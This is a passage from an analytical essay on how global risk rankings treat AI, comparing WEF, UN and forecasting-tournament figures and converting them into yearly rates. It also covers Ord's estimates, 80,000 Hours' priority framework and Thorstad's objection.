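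The UN's answers fit the WEF's in one respect. A respondent who expected serious harm from AI in 2030 would have ticked "In 1-7 years" on the UN's form and, on the WEF's, given AI a low score for the period to 2028 and a high one for the period to 2036.

### Converting a probability into a yearly rate

A 12 per cent chance by 2100 and a 0.35 per cent chance by 2030 are hard to compare because the periods differ so much in length. Converting each into a yearly rate makes them comparable. If a danger has the same chance h of striking each year, the chance of escaping it for T years is (1 − h)^T. That must equal 1 − P, where P is the chance that it strikes at some point in the period. Solving for h gives

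h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

The 12 per cent chance over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 gives an h of 1 − 0.88^(1/78), or 0.16 per cent a year. The 0.35 per cent chance over eight years gives 0.044 per cent a year. So someone who holds both views thinks the average annual risk over the whole period is nearly four times that of the first eight years.

The formula also implies that a longer horizon can move AI above another danger on probability only if somebody expects one of their yearly rates to change. If every rate stayed constant, then of any two dangers, the one with the higher rate would be more probable over two years, ten years or a century. The gaps would shrink as the most frequent dangers approached certainty, but the order would stay the same.

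### AI and nuclear war in three periods

The 2022 forecasting tournament asked for probabilities at three dates, and Hadshar gives the medians.

| Median chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |

The chance of getting through a later period without a catastrophe is the chance of having none by the end of the period divided by the chance of having none by its start. For the AI specialists, this is 0.88 ÷ 0.95, or a 0.926 chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 2051 to 2100 if there has been none by 2050. Over those 50 years, the average risk is 0.15 per cent a year.

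| Implied yearly rate | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI, AI specialists | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |

Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI in all three periods, by a factor of 50 before 2031 and by less than a factor of two afterwards. The gap narrows almost entirely because the yearly rate for AI rises almost thirtyfold after 2030, while the nuclear rate barely changes.

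Comparing the AI specialists' figures for AI with the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war gives a different order. Nuclear war ranks higher until 2030, and from then on the figure for AI is more than three times as high. But this comparison mixes two groups, and the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8 per cent, twice the superforecasters' figure. AI's lead would therefore be smaller if both figures came from specialists.

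One group of superforecasters gave estimates that would put nuclear war first in a ranking of extinction risks up to 2030, and AI first in a ranking up to 2050. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001 per cent against 0.0001 per cent). They thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050 (0.03 per cent against 0.01 per cent), and five times as likely by 2100.

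The yearly rates for the later periods need some caution, because they come from subtracting one median from another. Suppose that three forecasters give these probabilities:

| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 | Added after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| B | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| C | 6% | 7% | 1 point |
| Median | 2% | 7% | 1 point |

The median addition after 2050 is one point, and no forecaster adds five, although the medians for the two dates, 2 and 7 per cent, are five points apart. A thirtyfold rise in the superforecasters' AI rate is too big to result from comparing medians in this way, but the small decline after 2050 could easily do so. Only the individual forecasts would show whether it does.

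### Three reasons for AI's climb

A longer period gives a danger more time to occur. AI systems may also become more capable over that period, and so more dangerous in any given year. And people may rate distant dangers highly because they can't picture the distant future in detail.

A longer time horizon cannot by itself change a ranking by probability, as the formula shows, but it can change a ranking by expected loss. Suppose a small flood has a 50 per cent chance each year and does one unit of harm, while an AI accident has a 5 per cent chance each year and does six units. Over one year the flood ranks first, with an expected loss of 0.5 against 0.3. Over ten years, the accident ranks first, by 2.4 to 1.0, if the publisher counts only the first time each event happens. If the publisher counts every occurrence, the flood stays first, by 5 to 3.

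The WEF's respondents do not seem to have been adding up harm in this way. Geoeconomic confrontation was the only risk they scored lower over ten years than over two, but the total harm over ten years cannot be smaller, because it includes the harm from the first two. Most respondents were probably rating how bad each danger would be by around 2036, so the extra time for harm to add up explains little of AI's climb on that list.

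Growing capability fits the tournament's figures better, because the yearly rates for AI rise steeply after 2030. Hadshar reports that in the organisers' follow-up survey, which assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, AI specialists put the chance of human extinction at 6 per cent by 2100 and 7 per cent by 2200. They therefore expected most of the danger to come soon after AGI arrived. Superforecasters gave 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200, which places two-thirds of the danger in the twenty-second century. For the specialists, the danger depends mainly on when AGI arrives, while the superforecasters' answers look more like a modest danger that lasts a long time.

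In its chapter on AI, the World Economic Forum also expects the technology to become more dangerous as it improves. It describes companies using AI agents to develop better AI agents, which could speed up progress and leave the companies less able to understand their own systems. It adds that even gradual improvements could shift power from people to AI over the decade. However, WEF staff wrote the chapter with advice from experts, so it doesn't show what the survey's respondents had in mind.

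The vagueness of the AI entry is harder to rule out as a reason it ranks higher over ten years. The share of WEF respondents who expect a "stormy" world, with global catastrophes looming, rises from 8 per cent over two years to 19 per cent over ten. General pessimism would raise the scores of most risks and leave their order unchanged. But respondents may find it especially easy to attach that pessimism to AI, since the WEF's definition of the entry gives no examples of harm.

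Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk have no date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from prominent researchers, including 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and notes that many experts do not specify a timeframe. If Bengio's figure covers a century and the yearly risk is constant, the chance over the next ten years is 2.2 per cent. If it covers only the years to 2036, the ten-year chance is 20 per cent, nine times as high. AI's place on a ten-year list could be quite different under these two readings, and experts also mean different things by "doom".

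A survey could separate the three explanations fairly easily. If people gave probabilities for several periods and the yearly rates came out constant, AI's higher place over ten years would have to come from the longer period. If their estimates jumped when they were told to assume a particular capability, they would be reacting to capability. Vagueness would show up when the WEF repeated its survey. AI's ten-year score is 1.78 points above its two-year score, or about 0.22 for each of the eight years between them. If respondents really expect AI to get steadily worse until 2036, its two-year score should rise by about 0.22 with each edition and reach roughly 4.4 in January 2030, when the two-year list will run to 2032. If the score instead stays near 3.5 while AI keeps its high place over ten years, respondents are not really tying the danger to a date.

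### If advanced AI arrives soon

AI's place on a ten-year list of global risks is unusually sensitive to when people expect advanced AI. Older forecasts put its arrival well beyond ten years. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human jobs about as well as people, by 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years. An expert who accepted those dates could consider AI the greatest danger of the century and still rank it low on a list ending in 2036.

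Forecasts made closer to the event have also tended to predict slower progress than occurred. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress. That is a good reason to forecast an earlier date for AGI, though it doesn't prove that AGI will come early.

Suppose advanced AI brings a 0.24 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, the specialists' rate for 2031 to 2050, and there is no danger before it arrives. For nuclear war, the comparison uses the superforecasters' 0.067 per cent a year. The lists start at the beginning of 2026.

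| Danger | Two-year list | Ten-year list |
|---|---|---|
| AI, arriving at the start of 2028 | 0% | 1.9% |
| AI, arriving at the start of 2032 | 0% | 1.0% |
| AI, arriving in 2045 | 0% | 0% |
| Nuclear war | 0.13% | 0.67% |

People who agree exactly on how dangerous advanced AI would be can rank it above or below nuclear war on the ten-year list, depending only on when they expect it to arrive. AI ranks higher if it arrives before early 2033. Even a 50 per cent chance of arrival by the start of 2030, with no chance later in the decade, would give a 0.72 per cent chance of catastrophe and put AI narrowly ahead. On the two-year list, AI scores zero in all three cases, so even a large change of mind about the early 2030s would not affect its score.

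The same shift would also change the tournament's figures for 2030. If the rates that forecasters expected from 2031 began at the start of 2027, the specialists' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would rise from 0.35 to about 1.1 per cent, above the superforecasters' 0.50 per cent for nuclear war. The superforecasters' figure for AI would rise from 0.01 to about 0.15 per cent, still well below their figure for nuclear war.

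### How far ahead a ranking should look

The best argument for a short horizon is accountability. The people who wrote a list for 2028 will mostly still be in their jobs then and can be asked what they got wrong. A minister can be blamed for an emergency next winter but not for one in 2060. People may also forecast more carefully when they expect their forecasts to be checked. Karger and colleagues offer the lack of such a check as one explanation for the extreme long-run forecasts of the strongest believers in AI risk.

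Near-term forecasts should also be more accurate, although nobody knows how quickly accuracy falls over decades. The Forecasting Research Institute says one purpose of the tournament is to find out whether people who forecast well for 2024 also forecast well for 2030 and 2050. The first longer-range results will come in 2030.

A two-year forecast is usually most likely to be right if it assumes that little will change. A list of risks compiled on that assumption will be accurate in most years but useless in the year when something new happens, and this weakness matters a lot for AI.

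The argument for a long horizon is that preparation takes time. The World Economic Forum argues that AI's long-term risks depend on choices made in the short to medium term, and that common safety standards would need cooperation like that on nuclear or biological weapons. Such cooperation has been slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. If governments needed eight years to agree on AI standards and train inspectors, they would have to start in 2028 to be ready for a danger expected in 2036, but a ranking of risks over the next two years would not include that danger until 2034.

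This argument does not justify ranking everything to 2100, where the estimates are weakest and the ranking depends partly on how much people not yet born should count. If preparation takes eight years, the list should look only somewhat further ahead than that. The right horizon also differs between risks. A town can buy sandbags in a month, so a one-year list is fine for floods, while a new vaccine factory or an arms treaty needs a much longer one. A single horizon will therefore be too short for some risks and too long for others. Publishers could instead ask the same question about several periods, as the tournament's organisers did, and print a yearly rate for each, so that planners could look up the years that matter for their work.

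## From the size of a risk to its priority

Cancer causes about 8 per cent of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7 per cent, according to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice to people who want to do good. Cancer is the larger problem, but a donor with $3,000 would probably do more good by fighting diseases like malaria. The organisation's guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* reports that some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000, while many US government agencies will pay over $1 million to save one. Rich countries have already paid for most of the cheap ways to save lives, and the ones that remain are expensive.

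A list of risks ordered by likelihood, severity or expected loss has the same limitation. It can correctly rank one danger as the largest even when the next dollar would do more against another.

### Three ratios

80,000 Hours defines a problem's priority as the good that one extra dollar, or one extra year of work, would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so its framework splits the figure into three ratios. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, developed the first version. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes the ratios out as fractions:

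good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, or how much better the world would be without the problem. The second is tractability, or how much of the problem people would solve by, say, doubling their effort. The third is neglectedness, or the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the budget. This ratio is high when few people are working on the problem, because a dollar adds a larger percentage to a small budget. Multiplying the three ratios cancels the percentages and leaves the good done by the extra dollar.

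The ratios differ so much between problems that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, with two points for each factor of ten, and adds the scores. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on ending factory farming, which differ by a factor of more than 1,000, or over six points.

*Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives too much weight to its third ratio, neglectedness. A small budget is an advantage only if the first dollars do more good than later ones. 80,000 Hours thinks they usually do, because people take the best opportunities first, but accepts that in very small fields later dollars may do more. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only when others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. Both caveats matter for AI, because a field of thirty researchers may achieve little until it has enough people to check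 one another's work, and a danger may attract little money because nobody knows what would reduce it.

Scores also depend on how broadly someone defines the problem. "Combating malaria" scores higher than "global health" because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. Somebody who wanted AI to rank highly could compare AI's most neglected and tractable danger with the whole of climate change.

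### Smaller risk, higher priority

Suppose a foundation must choose whether to spend an extra $10 million on pandemic risk or AI risk. The table gives invented figures for pandemics and for two possible AI scenarios.

| Danger | Expected deaths | Current yearly spending | Share of the risk removed by doubling the spending | Deaths prevented by $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 1 million | $10 billion | 10% | 100 |
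| AI, if small and neglected | 300,000 | $200 million | 5% | 750 |
| AI, if large, well funded and hard to reduce | 3 million | $5 billion | 1% | 60 |

For pandemics, $10 million increases spending by 0.1 per cent. If a 100 per cent increase removes 10 per cent of the risk, a 0.1 per cent increase removes about 0.01 per cent, or 100 deaths. If the risk from AI is small and neglected, the same money increases spending by 5 per cent and removes 0.25 per cent of a smaller risk, or 750 deaths. In that case, AI is less than a third as dangerous as pandemics and its risk is harder to reduce, but it has more than seven times the priority.

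In the last row, AI is three times as large a danger as pandemics, but $10 million adds only 0.2 per cent to the budget and prevents 60 deaths. The foundation should choose pandemics, although a ranking by expected loss would put AI first.

A risk's priority also changes as spending on it grows. If every doubling of the budget removed the same share of the risk, the small and neglected version of AI would lose its advantage once spending reached $1.5 billion a year. 80,000 Hours says its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice. AI could therefore fall in priority because governments had started to pay for safety work, even if the danger was as large as ever.

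The 2022 forecasting tournament offers some evidence that people make this distinction. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks, and then the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. AI's share was smaller on this question than on the others, and in the survey after the tournament superforecasters put nuclear risk first.

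This is what one would expect from neglectedness, since the $50 billion question was the only one that removed existing budgets from the comparison. But superforecasters also thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, so they may have given it the extra money because of the size of the risk.

### The UN's eleven vulnerabilities

The United Nations combines importance with preparedness in its 2024 report. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how well multilateral institutions can identify a risk early, make it less likely and limit the damage, and the preparedness score averages these ratings. The UN then identified 11 "global vulnerabilities", which it describes as important risks that institutions are poorly prepared for. AI is one of them, although it ranked 17th of 28 on importance.

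| Risk | Importance | Preparedness | Global vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 37.2 (1st) | 4.8 | No |
| Large-scale pollution | 36.0 (2nd) | 4.6 | Yes |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 (3rd) | 4.0 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 (16th) | 4.2 | No |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 (17th) | 4.1 | Yes |
| Proliferation of non-state actors, such as terrorist groups | 30.8 (18th) | 3.9 | No |
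| Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 (19th) | 4.1 | Yes |

Climate inaction ranked as the largest danger, but it is missing from the 11 because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it than for anything else. The 11 are therefore not a list of the largest dangers.

The UN calls the vulnerabilities a "product" of the two scores, but no consistent rule could have produced this selection. Non-state actors ranked above power concentration on importance, and institutions were less prepared for non-state actors, yet only power concentration made the list. One simple rule is to multiply importance by the gap between the preparedness score and its maximum of 7. AI would then rise from 17th to about 7th, climate inaction would fall from 1st to 19th, and non-state actors would come 3rd. AI's exact place would mean little, because only three points out of about 90 would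 separate 5th place from 11th.

AI's low preparedness score comes almost entirely from one of the three ratings, how well institutions identify the risk. Respondents rated this 4.2 for AI, against an average of 4.7 for all risks. AI scored 4.0 for reducing the risk and 4.1 for limiting the damage, and the average for both was 4.1. Each person rated preparedness for only five randomly chosen risks, so roughly 200 people rated AI. If their answers typically fell 1.5 points from their own average, the margin of error is about 0.2 points. The gap in identification is therefore probably real, but the differences in the other two ratings are within the margin of error.

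Institutions might be poorly prepared for a risk because the work has been neglected for lack of money, which raises the risk's priority, or because nobody knows how to do the work, which lowers it. In the 2026 survey, 86 per cent of respondents said that funding for risk reduction was too low, allAfrica reports, but the UN singled out natural hazards and the collapse of multilateral institutions as underfunded, not AI. The obstacles that respondents stressed most were weak governance, lack of political consensus and loss of trust. If they are right about AI too, lack of agreement between governments may be a bigger obstacle than lack of money.

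AXA's experts are even less confident. In Europe, only 3 per cent of those who ranked AI among their top risks in 2026 thought public authorities were well prepared for it, against 9 per cent worldwide, according to Ipsos. These experts are the most worried about AI, so they probably judge the authorities more harshly than the whole panel would. A low figure would raise AI's priority only if the experts thought the authorities were better prepared for other risks.

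### Ord's estimates

Some assessments put AI first. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics.

These figures are Ord's own judgements after reading the evidence, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, he started from surveys in which experts gave roughly even odds that machines would outperform humans at almost every task within the century. An overall chance of 1 in 10 then implies a 1 in 5 chance of losing humanity's future if such machines arrive. Errors as large as Ord warned of could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, but not the order of AI and nuclear war. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure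 three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about 11 times the risk from nuclear war.

Nuclear war comes so far below AI because Ord would count a war that killed billions of people only if humanity could never recover from it. 80,000 Hours explains the reasoning with an example that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. For people alive today, the second is only about 1 per cent worse. It is far worse if future generations count, because it also prevents all of their lives.

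### How 80,000 Hours ranks AI

Ord estimated the size of risks, while 80,000 Hours ranks problems by priority. Its guide puts three at the top, "nearly tied": loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. War between great powers, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, global health and climate change come lower. 80,000 Hours expects climate change to be hugely destructive, but ranks it lower because it is unlikely to end civilisation and already attracts a great deal of money.

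80,000 Hours has ranked AI and pandemics as top issues since 2016. It applies the three ratios but settles the order by judgement. According to a passage quoted in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, one person gathers views from inside and outside the organisation and decides its position. The organisation also regularly surveys specialists and advisers "who share our values". Because these people are chosen partly for their values, their agreement is weak evidence that those values are right. 80,000 Hours itself is "pretty sure" that its order is wrong in some ways.

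The choice of entries affects the ranking here, as it does in surveys. AI fills two of the top three places because the list has separate entries for loss of control and concentration of power. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours removed three entries for improving how people choose and tackle problems, such as research into global priorities. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that it had never been clear how to rank such work against the problems it was meant to help with.

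Future generations strongly influence the scoring. In the framework's table of equivalents, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 per cent gets the same score for importance as curing cancer, which would save 100 million years of healthy life every year. If only people alive today count, a 0.1 per cent cut saves 8 million lives in expectation. At an average of 40 remaining years each, that is 320 million years of life, and a cure for cancer would save more than that within four years. The scores can be equal only if people not yet born count for a great deal. 80,000 Hours says that these equivalents are not fully up to date and depend heavily on values.

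AI could still rank highly if future generations didn't count. 80,000 Hours says that if only humans alive today mattered, AI and biological risks would plausibly remain its top issues, provided that transformative AI arrived as soon as 2030. If it also dropped its assumptions about AI, global health might come first.

Its own figures allow a rough check. At $3,000 a life, $1 billion spent on the best health charities would save about 333,000 people, if the charities could use that much money equally well. To save as many of the people alive today, $1 billion spent on AI would have to cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 24,000. That is about 1.1 per cent of the superforecasters' estimate of the risk by 2100, and 0.14 per cent of the AI specialists'. So even someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate could rank AI above global health if $1 billion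 of safety work removed just over a hundredth of the danger, but nobody has measured whether it would.

### Thorstad's objection

Many people who make AI the top priority base their case on how many generations could follow ours. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a million future generations, one per century for 100 million years. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that expecting such a long future conflicts with believing that extinction is likely, because a species in great danger is unlikely to last that long.

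In Thorstad's simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 1 in 6, Ord's estimate of the total risk from all dangers, the future is worth 5v, the value of five centuries. The risk would have to be about one in a million per century for the future to be worth a million centuries.

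Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The project therefore adds

fr × v/r = fv.

The value does not depend on the risk r. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 3 and someone who thinks it is 1 in 3,000 should both value a project that removes a tenth of the risk at a tenth of a century. The pessimist sees a larger danger but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

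This hardly changes AI's place among causes of extinction, but it shrinks AI's lead over ordinary good causes. On Ord's figures, removing a tenth of the AI risk cuts the total risk by 6 per cent and adds about 0.06v. Removing a tenth of the nuclear risk adds about 0.0006v, so the AI reduction is still worth 100 times as much. A programme that made life this century 1 per cent better for everyone would add 0.01v, a sixth as much as the AI reduction. If the future were worth a million centuries, the AI reduction would be worth about a million times as much as the programme.

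The usual reply is that the risk is high now and will fall later. Ord, for example, expects humanity either to bring the danger under control within a few centuries or to succumb to it. On this view, if humanity survives, it has a long and safe future. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming that risk is 1 in 6 and the danger later falls permanently to a lower level.

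| Later risk per century | Danger ends after this century | Danger lasts ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (no fall) | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7v | 0.4v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17v | 3.3v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 167v | 32v |

Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall both soon and very far, and that the reasons for expecting this are weak. Richer societies will spend more on safety, he argues, but growth also speeds up new technology, which may be where the worst dangers come from. He finds little evidence that humanity will grow wiser on the scale required. Settling other planets would take a long time, and it might protect people from an asteroid but not from a hostile AI system.

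A fall in risk may be easier to believe for AI than for any other danger, because the risk could peak when the technology first arrives. The specialists in the 2022 tournament seem to have expected such a fall. Their forecasts that assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070 put the chance of extinction over the whole of the next century at only about 1 per cent, while superforecasters expected the danger to grow. Even the specialists' figure belongs in the second row of the table, where the gain is at most 1.7v. People who claim a far larger value for reducing AI risk must assume a far safer future than these specialists predicted.

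### What the world spends

AI's priority also depends on how much others already spend on it. The climate, pandemic and AI figures below come from 80,000 Hours' guide.

| Danger | Total yearly spending | Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $1.6 trillion, or $100 billion on a narrower count | $6–10 billion |
| Pandemics | Under $10 billion on preventing the worst cases | $1 billion |
| AI | About $1 billion on alignment and control, with about 1,000 researchers | Not separated |
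| Nuclear war | About $100 billion on the weapons themselves | Tens of millions of dollars |

The nuclear total is an estimate for 2024 by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Foundations were already giving little to nuclear security when the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest donors, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field.

80,000 Hours puts climate spending at $1.6 trillion in its text and $100 billion in a chart, so AI is either 1,600 or 100 times more neglected than climate change. The gap between the two figures is worth more than two points on the framework's scale, as much as a tenfold difference in the size of the danger. The larger figure covers all climate finance, including solar farms that investors would have built anyway. Spending to prevent nuclear war is also hard to count, because whether money spent on warheads makes war less likely depends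 on whether deterrence works.

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, and some of that work also reduces the larger dangers. 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort, and accounts for indirect effort by lowering the tractability score, since other people will already have tried the easy ideas. That is reasonable in principle but hard to do for AI, because nobody knows how much of this reliability work would help prevent a catastrophe.

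Some AI risks are also more neglected than others. 80,000 Hours counts only tens of people working directly on AI-related concentration of power, compared with about 1,000 on alignment and control. The smaller field scores higher on neglectedness, but a count that small can be out of date within a year.

### Whether AI crowds out present harms

Critics also object that work on a speculative catastrophe diverts effort from helping people whom AI is harming now, through biased decisions, fraud or surveillance. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms and lets technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

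Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that raising public concern about catastrophe does not reduce concern about present harms. But the experiments did not measure how regulators use their fixed number of inspectors or how legislatures use their fixed number of sitting days.

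In at least one clear case, work on AI has crowded out work on other problems. Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused on AI and no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to it, so it expects its views on global health and factory farming to go out of date. The organisation was open about this choice, and a small team may well do better work on one subject, but people who use its list to compare AI with malaria will be comparing new research with old.

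The sums are too small to have left the largest causes short of money. Moving the whole $1 billion for alignment and control to global health would increase that budget by about 0.3 per cent. The objection is stronger within AI, where grants for research on loss of control and on biased hiring software may come from the same fund and go to people with similar skills. Some spending serves both purposes. Inspectors who can examine a company's models before release can look for discrimination and for dangerous abilities on the same visit, though they would need different tests for each.
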